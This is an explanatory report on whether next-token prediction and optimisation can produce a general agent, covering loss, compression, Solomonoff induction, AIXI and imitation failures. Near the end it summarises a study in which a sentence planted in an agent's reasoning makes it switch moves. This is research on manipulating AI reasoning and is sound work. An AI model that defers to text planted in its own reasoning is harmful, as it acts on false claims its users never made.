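# Whether prediction and optimisation can produce a unified, general agent

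## What the question asks

Most general-purpose AI systems in use in 2026 start out as language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by high reward more likely. Software around the model lets it search the web, run programs and work on a task for hours.

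Some researchers expect prediction and optimisation to produce a single agent that pursues goals coherently and adapts to whatever it encounters. Others expect a collection of skills, perhaps a very large one, and think a real agent needs something more. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use the same words differently, so this report first explains the methods and defines the terms.

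### Classifiers, loss and gradient descent

A classifier is a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, works through an example that classifies film reviews. The classifier reduces each review to six numbers, such as the count of positive words and the count of negative ones. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The sample review gets 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative".

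The loss is a number that measures how wrong that answer is, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the review was positive, the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If it was negative, the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.2. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

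Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. The gradient lists, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with more examples. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a hiker in a canyon who finds the river by always taking the steepest way down. The loss for their simple review classifier has only one lowest point, which gradient descent is guaranteed to reach. A deep neural network's loss can have many separate low points, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the lowest. In this debate, "optimisation" usually means gradient descent, whatever quantity it minimises.

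### A language model as a repeated classifier

Replacing the two labels with a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns the classifier's task into next-token prediction. The classifier now gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Formally, little else changes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out how similar the language-modelling loss is to the loss for classifying images. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position.

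The network first produces a score for each token, and these scores can be any numbers at all. A function by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, and the text "The cat slept on the".

| Candidate token | Score | *e* to the score | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
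|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.705 | 0.35 |
| sofa | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.259 | 1.35 |
| moon | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.035 | 3.35 |

Suppose the real text continues with "sofa". The loss is 1.35. The gradient for each score is the model's probability minus the correct one (1 for "sofa", 0 for the rest), which gives 0.705, −0.741 and 0.035. One full step against the gradient moves the scores to 1.29, 1.74 and −1.04. The probability of "sofa" rises to 0.59 and the loss falls to 0.53. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, not the scores themselves, and takes much smaller steps. Because all texts share the same weights, a correction for one sentence also changes the predictions for others. This sharing produces both generalisation and interference between skills.

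A later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), shows how a model that predicts single tokens can generate text. Given "So long and thanks for", the example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A separate step then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "all", the software appends it to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. Repeating these steps produces open-ended output from a fixed list of labels, the tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> different texts of ten tokens.

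A language model is a classifier, but very little follows from that. The label set and the loss determine what an output looks like and what counts as an error, but not what the network computes to get from the text to the scores. To assign a high probability to "Charles" and then "Darwin" after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the network must store that fact in its weights.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes a short proof that lowering the next-token loss is the same as raising the probability the model assigns to whole documents, so an objective defined one token at a time is also an objective about long texts. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) splits the average loss into the entropy of human writing, which is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's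 probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the average loss cannot fall below the entropy, which is greater than zero.

### Two senses of continuous prediction

Critics sometimes object that brains predict continuously and language models do not. The objection can mean two quite different things.

The question may mean prediction that runs continuously as data arrive. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft of a research agenda, describes such an agent. At each moment the agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts. Its internal state includes its weights, so it never has to stop learning. Csaky also proposes a curiosity reward equal to how much the latest weight update lowers the prediction loss on recent observations. Language models learn in a similar way during training, since the basic form of gradient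 descent handles one example at a time, but their weights normally stay fixed after release. A prompt can still teach a model a new task, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, by changing the context and the activity inside the network without changing the weights.

The other meaning is prediction of continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel in a video or the angle of a robot's elbow. The usual loss is the squared distance from the true value, so if the true angle is 20 degrees, a guess of 21 gives a loss of 1 and a guess of 60 gives a loss of 1,600. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out that cross-entropy does not take this kind of closeness into account. In the toy example, the loss depends only on the probability given to "sofa", regardless of whether the rest went to "mat" or to "moon".

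This second gap is narrower than it looks, because engineers can divide a continuous range into small bins and treat each bin as a token. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in general as sorting inputs that may be continuous into discrete categories before reasoning about them. The two senses are also independent. A video model with frozen weights predicts continuous quantities but learns nothing new, while a chatbot that retrained itself every night would keep learning but still predict discrete tokens.

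### Agents and policies

"Agent" has no settled meaning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, does not choose a definition and instead uses a mix of four properties: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, it affects the world with little human mediation, it behaves as if it pursued an objective, and it plans over many steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires a closed loop, in which the system perceives, keeps track of the situation, decides, acts, and uses the outcome to decide what to do next. A single call to a language model does not meet this requirement. Wilson and colleagues require more than either paper does. They hold that an agent's actions must follow from its own beliefs and desires, and that an observer must be able to explain the actions by them.

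Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat, through a chess engine that plans many moves ahead, to a human who chooses and revises goals and pursues some of them for decades. All three have a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. A policy is written π(*a* | *h*), the probability of action *a* given the history *h* of everything observed and done so far. This definition is broad enough to include a language model plus a method for picking tokens, with the text so far as the history and the next token as the action.

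The question also leaves open what counts as the agent. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate the model from its environment and from the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. They cite work on coding agents in which a better interface changed the results with the same model. The answer can therefore differ depending on whether "the agent" means the network alone or the whole system.

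Prediction and the pursuit of goals are closer in mathematics than in ordinary speech. Economists model an agent as a maximiser of utility, a score for outcomes. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, models it as a predictor with a second probability distribution that describes what it would like to observe. An animal whose preferred body temperature is 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to end the surprise. Levine shows how to translate one description into the other, except for the extra value that active inference places on gaining information. The second distribution is needed because a system that acted only to make its own forecasts come true would do best to stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing happens.

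### Four marks of unified, fluid agency

"Unified, fluid agency" is easier to test as four properties than as one, because a system can have some of them without the others.

A general agent should be able to combine skills from different domains. If it can read contracts and write programs, it should be able to write a program that checks a contract, without having practised combining the two. Without this requirement, a long list of separate abilities can pass for generality. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions that merely count capabilities for this reason.

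Goals should persist over time. Zhu and Cai warn that persistence covers several things that cannot substitute for one another, including the text of a conversation, a memory of past episodes and a task record that the system can resume after an interruption. An agent with perfect notes may still drift from the purpose they describe. The time horizon, a popular measure, relates to persistence only indirectly. It is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes about half the time, and Levine puts it at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. It uses human working time as a proxy for difficulty and does not measure how long the system can safely run unattended.

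Behaviour should also be consistent across contexts, reflecting the same beliefs and priorities whether a request arrives as code or as conversation. Economists state this requirement more precisely for preferences, which should not form a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up with the same goods and less money. A more basic requirement is consistency across repeated attempts at the same task. On τ-bench, an early test of customer-service tasks, systems that sometimes succeeded were much less likely to succeed on every repeat.

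The last mark, which "fluid" refers to, is that the system learns new tasks quickly. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use speed of adaptation as their main measure in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. François Chollet similarly defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills, the idea behind the ARC puzzle tests. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless reject this as a definition of general intelligence, because Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Two systems with the same final score can differ greatly by either measure if one needed three examples to reach it and the other needed three million.

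General intelligence has no agreed definition, and these marks do not supply one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that artificial general intelligence is "even less well defined than AI". Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions by two questions: whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important part. Some writers have declared that general AI is already here, and they may be right under one definition and wrong under another, even if everyone agrees on what each system did.

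Humans are also an awkward standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" does not refer to a fixed level, since people differ so much, and that human competence depends on a narrow range of familiar tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, because a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Their answer is the stronger argument for the four marks, which concern what an agent does within real limits. People abandon goals and behave differently at work and at home, so similar failures in a machine would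 not show a defect peculiar to prediction.

### The main positions

The most optimistic position is that prediction and reward will produce all four marks, given enough data and computing power. *The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophical paper, supports part of this position. It takes the success of deep learning as proof that finding statistical patterns is a very powerful way to learn, but leaves room for debate about how well the resulting systems capture the way human thoughts combine.

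A rival camp would keep prediction but change its target, so that a system learns to predict how the world will change, especially in response to its own actions. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, lean this way. They favour combining a world model with learning that needs no human labels, a category that also includes next-token prediction. A world model is information inside an agent that is enough to predict the effects of its actions.

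Other researchers think a learned model needs separate parts around it, such as a lasting memory and a fixed cycle for making decisions. This is the tradition of cognitive architectures such as Soar. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes the aim of these architectures as capturing many kinds of intelligent behaviour in a single set of interlinked processes. Today's harnesses already supply some of these parts, though engineers mostly add them to get tasks done rather than to model a mind.

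The most sceptical position is that learning from examples is the wrong kind of process. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) object to statistical learning, which fits a model to samples so that its average error on similar data is low. They argue that sound reasoning requires exact learning, which aims at rules that are correct on every valid input. They would keep learning but change its aim, whereas Ibias (2025), in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, rejects optimisation altogether, arguing that any method driven by a loss will overwrite old skills as it acquires new ones. Ibias has a stake in the matter, since Ibias's company, Avatar Cognition, offers one of the two alternatives the paper recommends. The other is JEPA, LeCun's design for a system that predicts abstract states of the world, so the camps partly overlap.

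## Why accurate prediction might require intelligence

Optimists argue that accurate prediction might require intelligence because text records the results of many kinds of thinking. A model needs some judgement about chess to predict the next move in the record of a game, and it needs to work out what a computer program does to predict what the program will print. If training keeps lowering the loss, the model may have to acquire the abilities that produced the text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor", or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

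The equivalence between predicting and compressing is exact, and the strongest version of the optimistic argument depends on it.

### Log loss as code length

Suppose a source produces four symbols with unequal probabilities, and someone wants to store its output in as few bits as possible. A good code gives short codewords to common symbols:

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
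| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

Each length equals −log₂ of the symbol's probability, which is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, measured in bits. The average is 1.75 bits per symbol, so a message of 1,000 symbols takes about 1,750 bits. Someone who wrongly believed the four symbols were equally likely would use two bits for each, or 2,000 in total. The extra 250 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove.

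Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of one half, but arithmetic coding can handle them. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at each token in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. The width of the final interval is the product of these probabilities, and any number inside it identifies the text. Writing down such a number takes at most about two bits more than the model's total loss on the text. The decoder runs the same model and retraces the steps to recover the text. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor by assigning a probability of 2<sup>−L</sup> to a text whose code is *L* bits long.

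Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. Used with arithmetic coding, Chinchilla reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format. It reduced recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. Training mainly on text had thus produced a model that was also of some use for predicting images and sound. However, the comparison leaves out the size of Chinchilla itself, which a recipient would need to unpack the files and which is much larger than the data sets in the test.

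### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

If better prediction is better compression, the ideal predictor would find the shortest description of whatever produced the data. Ray Solomonoff worked out such a predictor in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could be generating the data, lets each one make its forecast, and averages the forecasts, with more weight on shorter programs. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, gives a modern version. If program *p* is |*p*| bits long and assigns probability ν<sub>p</sub>(*x*) to the text *x*, the mixture assigns

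$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-|p|}\,\nu_p(x)$$

The weight 2<sup>−|p|</sup> is the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. Every extra bit of length halves it.

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M(*x*) ≥ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>ν<sub>p</sub>(*x*) for every program. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about loss:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_p(x) + |p|$$

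The left side is the mixture's total loss on the text, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that used the true program from the start. The difference is at most the length of that program, so if a 1,000-bit program describes the source, the mixture's excess loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the text is. If the source is also deterministic and produces only zeros and ones, the mixture makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, because each one adds at least one bit of loss.

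A toy mixture of two programs shows the mechanism. One program describes a fair coin and takes 2 bits, so its weight is 1/4. The other alternates 0 and 1 forever and takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32, an eighth of the coin program's. Each digit that fits the alternating pattern halves the coin program's weight, because that program gave the digit a probability of only one half. After three such digits the weights are equal, and after ten the alternating program has 128 times the weight of the coin program. The mixture then gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.996. Its total loss stays below 5 bits however long the sequence continues.

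The formula contains nothing specific to coins, grammar or physics, but it eventually learns any pattern that a program can generate. Many researchers therefore regard it as a mathematical ideal of learning from experience, although all it does is predict.

### AIXI: the ideal predictor with a goal

Marcus Hutter added action and reward around 2000, in a theoretical agent called AIXI. Its programs describe worlds, which take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. For each possible policy π, AIXI considers how much total reward *V* the policy would collect if program *p* were the true world, and it chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum:

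$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_p 2^{-|p|}\, V_p^{\pi}$$

An agent has ten pulls to divide between two levers. The left lever always pays 1. In a simple world, which takes 2 bits to describe and so has a weight of 1/4, the right lever pays nothing. In a more complicated world, which takes 4 bits and so has a weight of 1/16, it pays 10. Always pulling left earns 10 in either world, for a weighted sum of 3.1. Trying the right lever once and then staying with the better one earns 9 in the simple world and 100 in the complicated one, for a weighted sum of 8.5. AIXI chooses the plan with the higher weighted sum, so it explores without needing a separate rule for exploration.

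AIXI is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that prediction supplies most of what a general agent needs, because all of its knowledge comes from Solomonoff's mixture. But AIXI also needs a reward and a search for the best policy, and better prediction does not produce either. Ortega disputes the need for reward and extends the mixture to action without making reward fundamental.

### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

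Solomonoff's predictor learns by Bayesian inference, updating the probability of each hypothesis as data arrive. A language model can do something similar within a prompt, even with frozen weights, because it was trained to predict well.

Suppose that each training document records the flips of a different coin, and that the coins' biases are spread evenly from "always tails" to "always heads". After seven heads in eight flips, the forecast with the lowest average loss gives heads a probability of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. No single fixed number does well for all coins. To reach the lowest loss, the network has to estimate each new coin's bias from the flips so far, and it has to do so in its activity, since its weights do not change between documents. Ordinary text has hidden properties of the same kind, such as its language, its author and its subject. If θ stands for such a property, the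 best forecast is

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{text})$$

A prompt with a few worked examples provides evidence about θ, which in this case is the task.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this account on a small artificial language in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Five random generators, each with its own statistical patterns, produced about 10 million tokens of training text, and every document came from a single generator. Each prompt instead joined short, unrelated samples from one generator and left out the last token, which the network had to predict. With 64 samples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer Transformer (the design behind most language models) got about 81% right. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time, got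 about 96%. The ability to learn from the prompt disappeared when all the training text came from one generator. The Bayesian account predicts this, because the network then had no need to infer which generator had produced the text. The ability also failed for generators that were absent from training.

That last failure shows how far a finite model is from Solomonoff's predictor, which considers every computable source. Trained networks approximate Bayesian inference over the kinds of source they were trained on. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to widen that range by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequence, but networks that approximate a universal predictor on short programs are still far from being universal predictors.

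### How far real training is from the ideal

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's mixture exactly, because it includes programs that run for ever and no general method can identify all of them in advance. A computer can approximate the mixture from below more and more closely, but we can never know how close it has come. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will find the short program behind the data. The theory proves that an ideal predictor would learn everything learnable, but whether a trained network comes close is an empirical question.

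The guarantee also depends on the length of the true program, which may be very long. If a source's shortest program is a billion bits long, the bound allows about a billion bits of excess loss. Over ten trillion tokens of training text, that is 0.0001 bits per token, which hardly matters. But the bound is useless for a conversation of a thousand tokens, where guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens would lose only about 16,000 bits. Solomonoff's bound therefore guarantees that learning will finish but not that it will be quick, and quick learning is one of the four marks of a fluid agent. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples because they have already learned much of the structure that tasks share during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

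The length of a program also depends on the programming language. For pure prediction the choice of language adds only a constant, but for an agent a bad choice can do serious harm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen language can make AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy for as long as that policy keeps earning some reward. In the example with the levers, the language might have a very short program for a world in which touching the right lever ends all reward forever. AIXI would then never touch that lever, and it would never discover its mistake, because pulling the left lever gives no evidence against that world. A passive predictor does not have this problem, because its beliefs don't affect which data it receives, so it can learn from the data that it was wrong.

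A more practical objection is that rare reasoning steps barely affect average loss. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and that a model that can't do it has a loss 10 units higher on that token. Its average loss rises by only 0.00001. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to learn the step while easier improvements remain, such as in spelling or in knowing which phrases usually go together. If a text is full of arithmetic mistakes, a model even lowers its loss by predicting them. Defenders can reply that the easier improvements run out, and that the remaining loss above the text's entropy must then include the hard steps. I have found no theorem that settles how soon this happens.

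In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for signs of this pressure in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer was itself likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

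These figures are now out of date. McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it still scored higher and needed less reasoning when the answer was probable. A current model with a suitable harness can write and run a short decoding program that works equally well on any message. This removes the practical weakness but doesn't show that the network has lost the bias. These improvements also came largely from training and tools beyond next-token prediction, so they only partly support the view that prediction is enough.

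### How loss moved in 2026

Outsiders had little information about how well the leading companies' models predicted text until recently, when Pachocki's post published OpenAI's measurements since GPT-3.5. The post reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for the average cross-entropy loss, as Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

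The approximate losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

Average loss falls by only 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematical model, so small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in ability. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities to appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68.

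Most of the fall in loss is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had held out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in the trend in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

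The break need not mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, beginning with a model released around March. If so, part of the steep line reflects catching up, and its slope is a poor guide to the future. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which would affect the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. All this makes the factor of seven less certain, but gives little reason to doubt that the newest models predict better.

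### What a fall in loss shows about agency

Loss is useful for forecasting some abilities. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget if the ratio of training tokens to weights is fixed. Performance on tasks is therefore less erratic than many researchers had thought. But fitting such a curve requires a benchmark on which smaller models already have some success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by objecting that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

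Models can also become more capable while their pretraining loss stays about the same. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining loss at OpenAI barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

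In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models by fitting a line that predicts a model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace did not depend on better prediction. The result held whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code explains its curve. However, release date stands in for everything else that changed over time, and closed models may behave differently.

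Prediction scores do not always reflect a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to OpenAI, letting a model reason in writing does not reduce its perplexity, although reasoning clearly helps it solve problems. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some real texts, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

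A lower loss is much better evidence for some of the four marks of unified, fluid agency than for others. It is some evidence that a system can combine skills, because real texts mix subjects, and that it can learn quickly, because a good predictor must work out from the context what kind of text it has met. It is almost no evidence that a system keeps a goal for a week or treats the same request alike in code and in conversation. The held-out code stays the same whatever the model predicts, whereas an agent's actions change what it observes next.

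## How a predictor comes to act

The simplest way to turn a predictor into an agent is to have it do whatever it predicts a capable agent would do next. A model that forecasts a grandmaster's chess moves can play chess by making those moves. This method needs only records of experts at work, not a reward or a search for the best plan. If it worked in general, good prediction would be nearly enough for agency.

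In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that a model that predicts an expert perfectly can still make mistakes when it acts in the expert's place, because it treats its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Researchers train a model on records of many rounds of this game. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, which was always the prize.

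The model is a faultless forecaster. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model rightly predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It still gives each box 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the chosen box. If the model handles its own choice as it handled the expert's, it conditions on *a* using Bayes' rule:

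$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model therefore predicts the prize with probability 1, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2. The true probability is 1/2 in both cases. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

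The error enters through P(*a* | θ), which describes how the expert chooses. The model's own choice did not depend on θ at all. It was an intervention, an action set by the agent itself, which is no evidence about hidden facts that would otherwise explain it. The notation for an intervention is do(*a*). Since do(*a*) is equally likely wherever the prize is, it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the belief about θ stays where it was:

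$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a{=}1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives a more everyday example. How long a lawn sprinkler runs depends on the season, so a farmer who finds it running learns something about the time of year, but a farmer who turns it on does not. The pavement gets slippery either way. The general rule is to write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its causes, and then delete the factor for the variable that the agent has set.

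Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome but that the model cannot observe. If the model can observe where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. They give nearly the same answer if other observations reveal its location indirectly, and Ortega and colleagues think this limits the damage in many practical domains. Conditioning would also be correct if a host placed the prize in whichever box the player chose, because the choice would then determine the prize's location. Records of choices and prizes look the same whether the location influenced the choice or the choice determined the location, so the model needs causal information that the records do not contain.

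### Errors that feedback does not correct

Opening the box would end the delusion, since the frog is easy to see. In longer tasks, feedback can be too weak to correct a delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

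Suppose an imitator doesn't know which arm is best and gives arm 3 a 20% chance. It pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, which makes arm 3 three times less likely to be the best, relative to each of the others. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 8%. But if it mistakes its own pull for an expert's, the pull also makes arm 3 six times more likely, and the probability rises to 33% despite the loss. An imitator that conditions on its own actions in this way can therefore grow more confident in an arm that never wins.

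In three simulated runs of 20 pulls, the conditioning imitator settled on the best arm only once, and in another run it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. The intervening imitator explored more and favoured the best arm by the end of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains their results.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the same error in a small transformer. It was trained on generated games in which experts opened padlocks with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while the other five changed and only the experts knew them. The transformer learned the ten but could only guess the five, and it still predicted success as if an expert had set them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its forecasts and the truth was 1.39. Further training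 on its own attempts taught it to account for not knowing the full code, which cut the divergence to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%.

Language models run the same risk whenever they continue their own text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and picks the name "Maxwell" at random. The text now names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who wrote such sentences usually knew the answer, so the model continues as if the name were correct.

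Recent agents are still easily swayed by text in their own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that, on second look, its second choice was the correct move. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it switched to the planted move every time. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form showed that the planted sentence's content mattered more than the extra text. The planted sentence contained no new information about the grid, so this looks like the mechanism that Ortega and colleagues described. But the test isn't clean, because later steps of reasoning often do correct earlier ones, and a model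 trained to reason therefore has good grounds for trusting a sentence that begins with a double-check.

### Expecting to play badly later

Imitation can also fail when nothing about the world is hidden, because the model can be wrong about its own future behaviour. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

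Now train a model on players who choose at random, and ask it what a winner would play first. Of the random players who start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to win, because most of them spoil the sequence later. Of those who start with a heart, half win. Among winners, then, a heart is twice as common as a diamond as the first card:

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

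An agent that samples from this forecast starts with a heart two times in three. Yet if it started with a diamond, the same forecast would lead it to play diamonds in both remaining rounds and win. It usually avoids this plan, the best one, because the players in its training data could not have carried it out, so it wins two games in three when it could win them all. This matters for persistent goals because many worthwhile plans succeed only if the agent can count on its own later steps.

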